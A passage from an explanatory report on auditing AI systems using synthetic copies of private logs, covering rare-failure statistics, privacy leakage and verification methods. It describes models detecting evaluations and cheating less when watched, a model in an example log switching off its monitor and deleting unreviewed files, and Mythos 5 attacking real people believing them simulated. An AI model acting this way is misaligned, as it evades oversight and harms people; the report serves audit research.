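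Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour, the WildChat and Petri rankings were nearly identical. They warn that the rankings may agree because ordinary mistakes dominate both scores. A good overall ranking would then provide little information about rare and dangerous behaviour.

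### What a count of zero means

One failure in a sample of 100,000 replies gives an estimated rate of 0.001%, the lowest that the WildChat test could register. If the sample contains no failures, the true rate may still be higher than that. With *N* independent runs and no failures, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), or about 3/*N*

For 100,000 runs, this limit is 3 per 100,000. A model with that failure rate would fail 30,000 times in a billion conversations. An auditor would need about 30 million runs without a failure to bring the limit down to one in 10 million. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

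Grading errors add further uncertainty. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 also produces about ten false alarms per 100,000 replies. These could easily outnumber the real failures, so someone has to read the flagged replies to tell them apart.

The calculation also assumes that the substitute prompts are a random sample of real use. In the example log, the model switched off its monitor while it had command-line access. WildChat's users had no agent with that access, so even 30 million of their conversations would provide no evidence about that failure.

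An auditor who suspects where a failure occurs can find it with far fewer runs. In the file-deletion example, the model deleted files in 10% of the runs in which it was told that nobody would review its work, and in no others. A test with 30 such prompts has a 96% chance of producing a deletion, whereas a random mix of real tasks would need about 15,000 runs for a similar chance. The smaller test shows that the failure exists and when it happens. To work out how often it happens in use, the auditor also needs to know the share of real runs in which the model is told this (0.2% here), which comes from the developer's private data.

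### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal thousands of times and then a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with its words sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

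Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts. They first measure how likely each prompt in a small set is to produce the behaviour. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Their forecasts assume that for large *n*

−ln *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

They fit the constants *C* and *k* to the ten most dangerous prompts in the set. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a weapon, and one in 1,000 has more than a one-in-10,000 chance. Between those two points, the left side of the formula falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in *n*, the auditor can forecast, without having seen a harmful answer, that the most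 dangerous prompt in 100,000 will succeed about once in 60 attempts.

In one test, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the most dangerous prompt, about a third of the forecasts were too low, the more harmful kind of error. The method assumes that the small and large sets come from the same source, so it doesn't correct for unrepresentative prompts. Most of the tests also relied on the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which companies are reluctant to reveal.

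Angell and colleagues speed up the measurement for a single prompt with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect answers from the altered version, and give each answer a weight that corrects for the change:

estimated probability = (1/*k*) × the sum over all *k* answers of *h*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ

Here *h*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise, *p*ᵢ is the probability that the real model would write that answer, and *q*ᵢ is the probability that the altered model would. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the real one to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Fifty such answers in a sample of 500 would give an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000.

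With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about that size, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. It requires the model's weights, so the developer of a proprietary model would have to run the method or give the auditor unusually deep access. The tests covered single questions to models that do not reason before answering, and did not include agents.

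A substitute prompt can match the topic and meaning of a private one and still give a very different failure rate. In the same study, Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording.

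In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviors using only the model's replies. To study excessively long answers, a program might send random prompts, keep the 10% that produced the longest answers, and generate variations whose answers are at least as long as the shortest in that group. It then repeats the process with the new set. If half of the set produced by the third round exceeds the length chosen as excessive, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. Some estimates needed as few as 200 runs.

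This works because length is a matter of degree, so the program can measure whether it is getting closer. Switching off a monitor is a yes-or-no event, so an auditor would first need a way to score near misses. The prompts are also strings of word fragments chosen by a random procedure, and they need not resemble anything a user would write. Eshra and colleagues say that the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use.

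### The nuclear classifier

Artificial prompts have already helped two organisations that could not show each other their data. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier that flags conversations about making nuclear weapons. The NNSA could not reveal classified information, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations, so the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it was allowed to share, along with some example prompts.

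Anthropic used the examples to generate test prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that there were more than 300. The company ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic and the NNSA then refined the classifier and repeated the process. In preliminary testing, it caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms.

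These figures measure detection on chosen cases, not how many of Claude's users ask about nuclear weapons or what share of the classifier's alarms would be correct in real use. The overall accuracy of 96.2%, together with the other two figures, implies that about 73% of the test prompts were dangerous, but such conversations are rare in real traffic.

If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on those 80. If one real conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, the same classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one, even with a perfect test result.

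Anthropic found false alarms after it started using the classifier on real conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing them. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. The company concluded that the classifier worked well in practice, but that the synthetic prompts had missed many of the ambiguous cases in real use.

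### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that a prompt is artificial. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were recognisable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution". GPT-5.2 labelled simulated deployments as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

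*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. It measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

They also found a possible weakness in deployment simulation. Conversations with some companies' models looked more like real use than conversations with other companies' models, even after a new model had rewritten the last nine messages. Williams and colleagues' comparison does not show whether this matters, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own release. An auditor who uses WildChat gives a new model conversations in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that it did not write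 them.

Models do not always mention that they have noticed a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models, that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

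It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task in which it could cheat by taking a shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and tested one sentence in one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. If the effect is general, an auditor whose prompts are obviously artificial could underestimate a failure rate by a factor of five.

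Other evidence points to a smaller effect, at least in some models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others, which found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

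Believing that a prompt is artificial can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An auditor therefore cannot assume that artificial prompts always understate a failure rate, or dismiss a failure because the model thought it was in a simulation.

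An auditor can estimate the effect of a model recognising a test by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of one, as peralice did. The model may still notice signs the auditor missed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

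## Does a synthetic copy hide what the developer needs to hide?

A synthetic copy can reveal some of what the developer's records contain, while running substitute prompts exposes none of those records. How serious the leak is depends on whether the developer wants to protect people, trade secrets or hazardous knowledge.

### People

A user whose conversation resembles thousands of others is fairly safe, even in a copy made without differential privacy. Suppose 3,000 runs in the log are about late parcels. If the generator reproduces each kind of run at its real rate, a copy of 100,000 rows will contain about 3,000 such runs, give or take 55. Adding or removing one customer changes the expected number by one, which is too small a difference to detect.

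Suppose that a single run combines a rare illness, a small town and a question about bankruptcy. About 63% of copies will contain that combination if the person is in the log, and none will if the person is not. An attacker who finds the combination in a copy therefore knows that the person used the service.

The same lack of similar records makes this person hard to model. A generator can learn from thousands of parcel conversations which details go together and which vary freely. With only one conversation, it can only repeat the details, which exposes the person, or blend them with more common ones, which misrepresents them. Zhao and colleagues add that a better generator can increase the danger, because the fine correlations that make a copy more faithful also give an attacker more information.

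### Planted texts

In tables of hospital records, ordinary generators protected typical patients and exposed most of the unusual ones. The pattern can differ for synthetic text. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, measured this by planting texts called canaries in two public collections, one of 43,296 movie review excerpts and one of 120,000 news articles. For each collection they prepared 1,000 canaries, chose about half at random, and inserted each of those 12 times. They trained a language model on the result without differential privacy and had it write a synthetic collection of the same size. The attacker then had to work out which canaries the model had seen.

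The best attack on the copy was a simple one that counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in the synthetic text and used the counts to calculate how probable a planted text was. It then compared this probability with the average from four reference copies, which the attacker had made, some with the planted text and some without. The table shows how often the attack ranked a randomly chosen included text above a randomly chosen excluded one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

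| Planted text | Attacker sees only the copy | Attacker can query the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary movie review | 74% | 91% |
| Unusual text among movie reviews | 62% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary news article | 68% | 99% |
| Unusual text among news articles | 65% | 99.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly lower headline figures for the copy, 71% and 66%.)

The copy leaked much less than the generator. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an attacker could use the copy to identify only 10% of the included movie reviews and 5% of the included news articles. A planted text had to appear 16 times before the copy exposed it as much as the generator exposed a text that appeared once or twice. Releasing the generator, so that auditors can request particular kinds of run, is therefore much riskier for a developer than releasing only a copy.

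The attacker in this experiment also knew the rest of the private collection and how the model was trained. A real attacker would usually know less, and most users' conversations do not appear 12 times. But the test shows that artificial text can reveal who is in the original data, and a developer could run the same test on its own generator before releasing anything.

As the planted texts became stranger, the generator memorised them better but the copy revealed less about them. For the strangest texts, an attacker with only the copy did little better than chance. A generator prompted for a movie review starts with the usual words and is then unlikely to produce a bizarre passage from its training data. This protects a user who wrote something odd, but a very strange agent transcript may also leave almost no trace for an auditor to find.

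Among the movie reviews, the most exposed planted texts began normally and ended strangely. When the first 30 words of a 50-word text were ordinary, the attack scored 76%, compared with 67% for equally improbable texts without such an opening. The result was less consistent for news. A customer's message that opens with a routine question and ends with an account number has the same structure, as does a run that starts as a program repair and ends with the monitor switched off.

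The copies rarely repeated a long passage. Of the 47 four-word sequences in a planted text, an average of 4.9 appeared somewhere in the copy if the model had seen the text, and 4.1 if it had not. A search for copied sentences would therefore have found nothing wrong. An auditor also could not have reconstructed the planted text, because the attack detected only small shifts in how often words occurred together.

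### Privacy as a claim to be tested

Companies that sell synthetic data often rely on such searches for copied records. Zhao and colleagues object that records are not private merely because they are artificial. They see privacy as a claim about what an attacker could infer, which whoever makes it should support with evidence. They ran a keyword search on about 18,200 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Among the papers at one 2025 conference that used synthetic data, only a small minority mentioned privacy and also included a formal guarantee or a test by attack. A keyword search is a crude measure, but their comparison of seven commercial tools supports the same conclusion. They credit only DataCebo, the company behind the Synthetic Data Vault, with a quantifiable guarantee, which applies only when the user chooses differential privacy.

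Zhao and colleagues want anyone who presents synthetic data as private to state which attack the data should withstand, which risks the privacy claim does and doesn't cover, and what evidence supports it. For the example log, a developer might claim that someone who sees only the copy, but knows every other user's records, can barely tell whether a given account is in the log. The developer would also say that the claim doesn't cover a document that many users shared, and would give the epsilon, the privacy unit and the results of a planted-text test. The developer should also give δ, because the small chance of failure it allows can fall entirely on the rarest records.

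Zhao and colleagues accept that a synthetic copy is a sensible precaution even if nobody can prove how much it protects, provided that the developer does not then present the copy as evidence of privacy. The law does not always require such evidence. They cite a 2024 Utah law as an example of American legislation that treats synthetic data as non-personal if it lacks direct identifiers, whereas European data protection authorities want a case-by-case assessment of what someone could still infer.

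### Trade secrets

Differential privacy hides the contribution of one record, but many trade secrets are facts that thousands of records share. If all 70,000 user transcripts begin with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), removing one still leaves the generator 69,999 copies of the prompt to learn from. The generator can therefore reproduce the prompt word for word without breaking the privacy guarantee. It can also reveal the names of internal tools, the design of a test, or a trick that worked in 300 of the attacks.

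A differentially private copy is meant to preserve overall trends, as Ponomareva and colleagues note, but the developer may want to hide an overall trend. The developer can delete the system prompt before fitting the generator, but it cannot delete the failure rate without removing what the auditor wants to check. The noise does not hide the rate either. With an epsilon of 1 applied to a single count, the published number of successful attacks would be within three of the true 900 about 95% of the time.

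Other methods hide a chosen statistic on purpose. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, consider data holders such as a cloud company that wants to share performance records without revealing what mix of servers it owns. They measure privacy by the probability *p* that the best possible attacker guesses the secret number to within a tolerance *t*. They measure the damage to the data by the distortion *D*, which is the average distance that values must move to turn the original distribution into the released one, in the worst case. If the secret is a mean, then any method must satisfy

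*D* > (⌈1/*p*⌉ − 1) × *t*

where ⌈1/*p*⌉ is 1/*p* rounded up to a whole number. A failure rate is the mean of a yes/no column, so the bound applies to it too.

In the example log, 9% of the attacks obtained harmful help. Suppose the developer wants a rival to have at most a 20% chance of guessing this rate to within one percentage point. Each guess covers a range two points wide. With that limit, covering all the rates that the released data allow must take at least five guesses, so those rates must span more than eight points. At least one of them is then more than four points from the released rate, whatever method the developer uses.

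Lin and colleagues' method comes close to this limit. It divides the possible values into bins and moves the statistic to the middle of its bin. With bins ten points wide, the developer would alter records to turn any true rate between 0% and 10% into 5%. A rival who considered all rates equally likely beforehand would have a 20% chance of guessing the true rate to within one point, and the distortion would be at most five points. When Lin and colleagues hid the average traffic of 117,277 Wikipedia pages, the method caused no more distortion than the theoretical minimum. Methods that add random noise did worse, although they were designed for a different kind of privacy.

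However, the auditor sees the same 5%, and so could not tell a model that gives harmful help in 0.5% of attacks from one that gives it in 9.5%. The developer could tell the auditor the real rate in confidence, but then the copy would contribute nothing to that part of the audit.

Hiding a statistic makes more sense when the audit does not depend on it, as with the average computing cost of a run. Even then, a rival might estimate the cost from another column, such as the number of commands. Lin and colleagues' analysis covers one secret at a time and gives no guarantee for repeated releases. If one copy of a log shows that a rate is between 0% and 10%, and a second copy with different bins shows that it is between 5% and 15%, anyone with both copies knows that it is between 5% and 10%.

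### Hazardous knowledge

Suppose a developer reports that its model can answer difficult questions about biological weapons, and its evidence is the model's correct answers. If a synthetic copy of an answer is also correct, publishing it makes the dangerous information public. If the generator has introduced errors, an expert who reads the copy cannot confirm that the original was correct and may underestimate the model's capability.

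Differential privacy doesn't resolve this dilemma, because it protects individual records, while dangerous information is harmful regardless of whose record it came from and may appear in many answers. Adding errors on purpose isn't reliable either, because a partly wrong answer may still contain the difficult step. An expert would therefore have to check every synthetic answer before release. The developer could instead publish answers to harmless questions of similar difficulty, but it would have to show that skill on those questions implies skill on the dangerous ones.

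Auditors can do much of their work without seeing the questions or answers. For each of the 20,000 test items in the example log, the developer could publish a broad category, the model's score and each grader's decision. An auditor could then recompute the average score and its uncertainty, measure how often the graders agreed, and check whether the finding depends on one category. These would be real results, so no generator could distort them, and withholding the questions would keep future models from training on them. The auditor still could not tell whether the graders were right or whether the questions tested a relevant skill, and could not look for failures that nobody had labelled.

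Reporting standards for chemical and biological tests try to fill part of this gap with descriptions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models, drawn up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Among other things, a report should state:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and what score would rule the dangerous ability in or out
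- how many items the test has and how they are scored
- who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed
- which version of the model was tested, and with which safeguards switched on
- the average result, its uncertainty and the number of runs
- how people performed on the same test, or why no comparison was possible

The standard also calls for one sample question and answer, with the dangerous parts redacted if necessary. The paper's example gives the approximate length of the longer redacted passages and the question's difficulty, which is at the 54th percentile of the test. A reader can therefore judge how demanding the task is without learning how to do it. A synthetic question would have to be labelled as invented, and readers would learn less about the real test from it.

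Under STREAM, developers may leave out other sensitive details without losing marks if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. This avoids the dilemma by letting a few trusted people read the real content. But STREAM grades only how well a developer describes a test, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks. Developers need to report only summary statistics, not a score for each item, and the first version of STREAM does not fully cover red-teaming.

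*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more restrictive. It places a study's main findings, its limitations and results on public benchmarks in the public tier. Detailed methods, full threat models and in-depth analysis go only to trusted networks of experts. Private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses stay private, a category that would cover most of the 900 successful attacks in the example log. The brief also says that the tier for some items may depend on the results, so the public might learn less about a test because the model did well on it.

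Outside evaluators already publish results from biological tests without releasing the questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation where two of STREAM's authors work, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. It reported that the model beat every expert's score on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests, and that its results on longer agent tasks were strong but less conclusive. Readers learn the finding from someone other than the developer but cannot recalculate it.

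## How can results from a copy be checked, and what access could replace it?

The company under audit also builds the synthetic copy. If a copy of the example log shows no misused passwords, the generator may have lost those 59 runs by accident, or the company may have deleted them before fitting the generator. The copy would look the same in both cases, so the auditor needs some access to the original data to tell an error from a deliberate omission, even if that access is only the answer to one question.

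### Running the auditor's code on the original data

Statistical agencies provide such contact through a procedure they call validation. A researcher writes an analysis on a synthetic copy, and the agency then runs the same code on the original data. The US Census Bureau set this up for the SIPP Synthetic Beta, a copy of a household survey with matching tax and benefit records. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* gives the steps:

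1. The researcher applies with a short description of the project and a list of variables. The Bureau usually decides within five business days.
2. The researcher downloads four synthetic files and writes a program that runs on them without errors.
3. The researcher sends the Bureau the program, its results and a memo that describes the output.
4. Staff run the program on the original data.
5. Staff check whether the output could reveal anything about an individual, and email the approved results.

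The service is free, and a simple request can take as little as seven business days. The Bureau limits how much output each project can validate and strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the copy alone.

An AI auditor could do the same with code that compares password misuse across tasks and tools. The result would be right even if the generator had put the 59 cases in the wrong tasks, because the copy only needs the right columns and formats. According to *Developing synthetic microdata through machine learning for firm-level business surveys* (2025), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe recommends synthetic files for testing code before making a slow request to run it on internal data.

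### How often the findings held

Stanley and Totty, two Census Bureau economists who had worked on the validation service, measured how far researchers could have trusted the copy without it. In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, they ran the same analyses on the SIPP Synthetic Beta and on the original data, which cover about 783,000 people. The copy reproduced simple descriptions well, with a typical error of 8% in means, medians and similar figures. Medians were the most accurate. For regressions and other statistical models, the typical error was 24%.

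They also compared the conclusions that a researcher would have drawn from 94 model estimates:

| Result from the copy | Estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original data | 59 | 63% |
| Missed a real relationship | 31 | 33% |
| Showed a relationship that was not there | 2 | 2% |
| Showed a relationship in the opposite direction | 2 | 2% |

The copy therefore rarely showed a false relationship, but it missed a real one in a third of the cases. Validation corrects false relationships more reliably than missed ones, because researchers tend to submit findings that look interesting and have no reason to ask about a relationship that doesn't appear in the copy.

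The copy did badly on changes in one person's earnings over time, probably because its generator had modelled levels of earnings and not changes. It did worst when Stanley and Totty merged in outside data after the copy was complete, because those variables were not in the data used to build the generator. An auditor would have the same problem after adding a new column to a copied log, such as the version of the monitoring software on each date. Stanley and Totty regard their results as a lower bound on how well synthetic copies can perform, because newer generators can do better than the regression method used for this one.

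The Bureau also made a synthetic file of 21 million business records from 1976 to 2000. *Usage and outcomes of the Synthetic Data Server*, a preliminary paper by Vilhuber and Abowd (2015), reports that only 5 of 79 projects on this file had asked for validation. Three of the five asked for more results than the disclosure rules allowed. For four requests, the confidence intervals from the copy and the original overlapped by averages of 10%, 16%, 22% and 87%. A user with only the copy could not have known which of these projects was the accurate one.

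The economists Bertrand, Kamenica and Pan used the household survey to study how much of a couple's income the wife earns. In several other datasets, they had seen the number of couples drop sharply at the point where the wife begins to earn more than the husband. The survey's synthetic copy showed no drop. Because they had seen it elsewhere, the economists asked for validation, and the drop appeared in the original data. An auditor whose synthetic copy shows no file deletions in unreviewed work may have no other dataset to suggest that the original contains them.

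It is unclear whether either service still runs. The Census Bureau introduced a new process for the survey file in July 2024 and still described it as open in July 2025, but Stanley and Totty, in a chapter that cites work from 2025, write about the service in the past tense. For the business file, an archived page, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database (SynLBD)*, describes a validation procedure. The current page, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database*, describes an experimental product and research into a differentially private version but does not mention validation.

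Labour is one obstacle to a larger service. Census staff read each program, ran it by hand and reviewed the output, and programs often broke because the researcher had used different software. Stanley and Totty think much of this work could be automated. *Validation Server* (MacDonald, Tyagi and colleagues, September 2024) presents a prototype of an automated system for government records.

### Verification servers

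A verification server reveals less, because it reports how close the synthetic result is to the real one but not the real result. Barrientos, Bolton and colleagues built one for data on the careers of US federal employees. Users looked for racial pay gaps in a synthetic copy, then learned from the server which gaps also existed in the original data. One gap found in both was between Black and white women, and it had widened over time.

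*Differentially Private Verification of Survey-Weighted Estimates* (Lin and Reiter, 2025) points out that even these answers leak information, so an agency may want to add noise to them. A common design splits the original data into groups, repeats the analysis in each group, and publishes a noisy count of the groups in which the finding holds. Removing one record can change only one group's result, so a little noise is enough to hide the change.

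This design works poorly for rare failures. Suppose a server splits the log with the 20 file deletions into 50 groups of 2,000 runs, and an auditor asks whether deletions are more common in unreviewed work. The deletions would fall into about 17 groups, and the other 33 would show no link because they contain no deletions. If the server required the link to appear in most groups, it would reject a true finding.

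### Why a developer is not a census bureau

Unlike the Census Bureau, which has little stake in whether wives earn more than their husbands, an AI developer has a large stake in its failure rate. If the developer runs the auditor's code on the original data using its own computers, an auditor who distrusts the synthetic copy has equal reason to distrust the result. The service would need an outside operator, or hardware that can prove which program ran on which data.

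Privacy rules can also hide failures. Census staff look closely at results from small samples, because a figure based on a few people may reveal something about one of them. A developer that applied the same rule to its log could refuse to release a result about 12 refund runs. This would do little to protect customers, since the number of times a model lied about a policy file reveals almost nothing about them. The developer and an auditor could agree in advance to exempt counts of failures from the rule.

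Validation can detect an unlabelled failure if the auditor thinks to check for it. For example, the developer could run a grader for false claims on every real transcript and report the number of hits. Finding failures the auditor hasn't thought of is harder. An auditor could ask a language model to describe anything strange in the transcripts, but its output would be free text that quotes private conversations, and someone would have to review every line before release. Limits on the number of requests are also a problem, because an auditor looking for unknown failures needs to try many analyses. Stanley and Totty see such limits as an advantage in economics, because they make it harder to try many analyses and publish only the striking one.

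### Checks designed for rare failures

An auditor can test a generator by having an independent person add, say, 12 runs with an invented failure to the log, all labeled "none", before the developer fits the generator. A faithful copy of 100,000 rows would contain about 12 of them, and 95% of faithful copies would contain between 6 and 19. If the auditor finds only 2, the generator has almost certainly lost some, because chance alone would leave two or fewer in only about one faithful copy in 1,900.

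Planting many kinds of failure in the log gives a rough measure of what a copy loses. If an auditor plants 30 kinds and all 30 appear in the copy, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the generator drops fewer than 10% of similar failures. That limit may not apply to the unlabelled failures in the log, since nobody knows what they look like. The test also proves little if the planted failures are easy to recognise, because a dishonest developer could preserve them and delete the others.

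An auditor could plant failures from outside by opening ordinary accounts, provoking a particular failure in each, and later looking for those failures in the copy. The developer would not know which runs to protect. If the privacy unit is a user, the auditor needs a separate account for each planted run.

Researchers have planted records in data to study privacy, as Meeus and colleagues did with texts in movie reviews. Anthropic had an unplanned test of this kind when its nuclear classifier caught prompts from red-teamers who did not know it was running. Both cases show that planting records is practical, but neither measured whether a synthetic copy keeps the failures found in the original data.

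A second safeguard is a public list of everything the developer removed, merged or capped before making the copy, with the number of runs and the reason for each change. Readers could then distinguish "no weapons transcripts" from "900 weapons transcripts withheld as hazardous". The list would cover only deliberate changes, not patterns that the generator failed to reproduce. The list can also conflict with differential privacy if a category held only one run.

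The developer could also give the original data to an independent custodian, such as a government AI safety institute. The custodian could compare failure counts in the copy and the original, run validation requests, and check whether any alarming synthetic row resembles a real run. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, but it would put private conversations and successful attacks in a second place from which they could leak. The custodian would also depend on the developer to hand over a complete log.

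### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography can make it harder to alter the log later. The developer passes each record through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short code. Changing one letter of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. The developer then combines the codes in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until a single code remains. Publishing that code commits the developer to all 100,000 records without revealing any of them. (The developer should add a secret random number to each record first. Otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short row by hashing every possibility.)

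Later, the developer can prove that a run was in the log by showing that run and 17 intermediate codes. An auditor could use this for spot checks. If the developer publishes its commitment to the transcripts as the runs happen and afterwards relabels all 59 password runs as "none", an auditor who reads 5,000 transcripts at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 59. If the developer changes only the single run with the monitor switched off, the auditor has a 5% chance of catching it.

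A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing the auditor that a program ran correctly on the committed data while revealing only the result. A developer could use one to prove that exactly 59 records are labeled as password misuse. In principle, the developer could also prove that it fitted the generator as promised, though such a proof takes far more computation than the fitting itself.

Neither technique can show that the log was complete when the developer committed to it, or that the labels were right. A correct proof also does not mean that the copy is good, because a developer could prove that it had honestly run a generator that loses every rare failure.

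Hash commitments are routine in other fields. Web browsers, for example, check websites' certificates against public logs that work this way. But there are apparently no synthetic copies of AI safety results to audit, so no one has yet tested planted failures, lists of removals, custodians or proofs on a real one.

### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

An auditor whose code can run on the original data does not need a synthetic copy. The auditor can develop the code using a description of the data format and a few invented examples, then send it to where the data are held. This arrangement, called remote execution, requires both sides to trust the computer that runs the code. NIST is working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, on evaluations that use data their owners cannot share.

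The most advanced demonstration so far also used OpenMined's software. In the summer of 2026, two outside groups tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, used unpublished prompts from the industry body MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own.

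The test took place in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code it has loaded. Google and the evaluator first approved the code, then sent in the encrypted weights and prompts. Some of the code was secret, and each side could hide those parts from the other, provided that they could call only functions from an agreed list, none of which could send data out. An evaluator could then approve code without reading it, because the code could not leak the prompts.

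The pilot fell short of this design in two ways, according to the account of the technical report in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Some of Google's code could not be inspected and was not covered by the restrictions, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), presents the method as cryptographic evidence that both sides' secrets stayed private.

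Enclaves can also have flaws. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes several vulnerabilities that the firm found in an enclave system for processing private messages. Meta fixed them before launch. Trail of Bits concludes that enclaves "aren't a silver bullet", because any input that the hardware does not measure can become a way in for attackers.

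The pilot needed less than 5% extra computing, by the chip maker's figures, and most of the expense was for legal agreements and code review. The model fitted on one graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. Still, the pilot was a clear advance on a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes that earlier trial, which used an open model in place of Anthropic's and questions from a public biology dataset.

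AVERI graded the replies and gave Google a confidential report. Google published no safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how the model performed. Like other tests with substitute prompts, this test could not check the developer's log. The same setup could do so if the developer supplied its transcripts and the auditor supplied a grader. The enclave would release only the grader's counts. The developer would never see the grader, so it could not train a model to evade it.

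### Investigators on the premises

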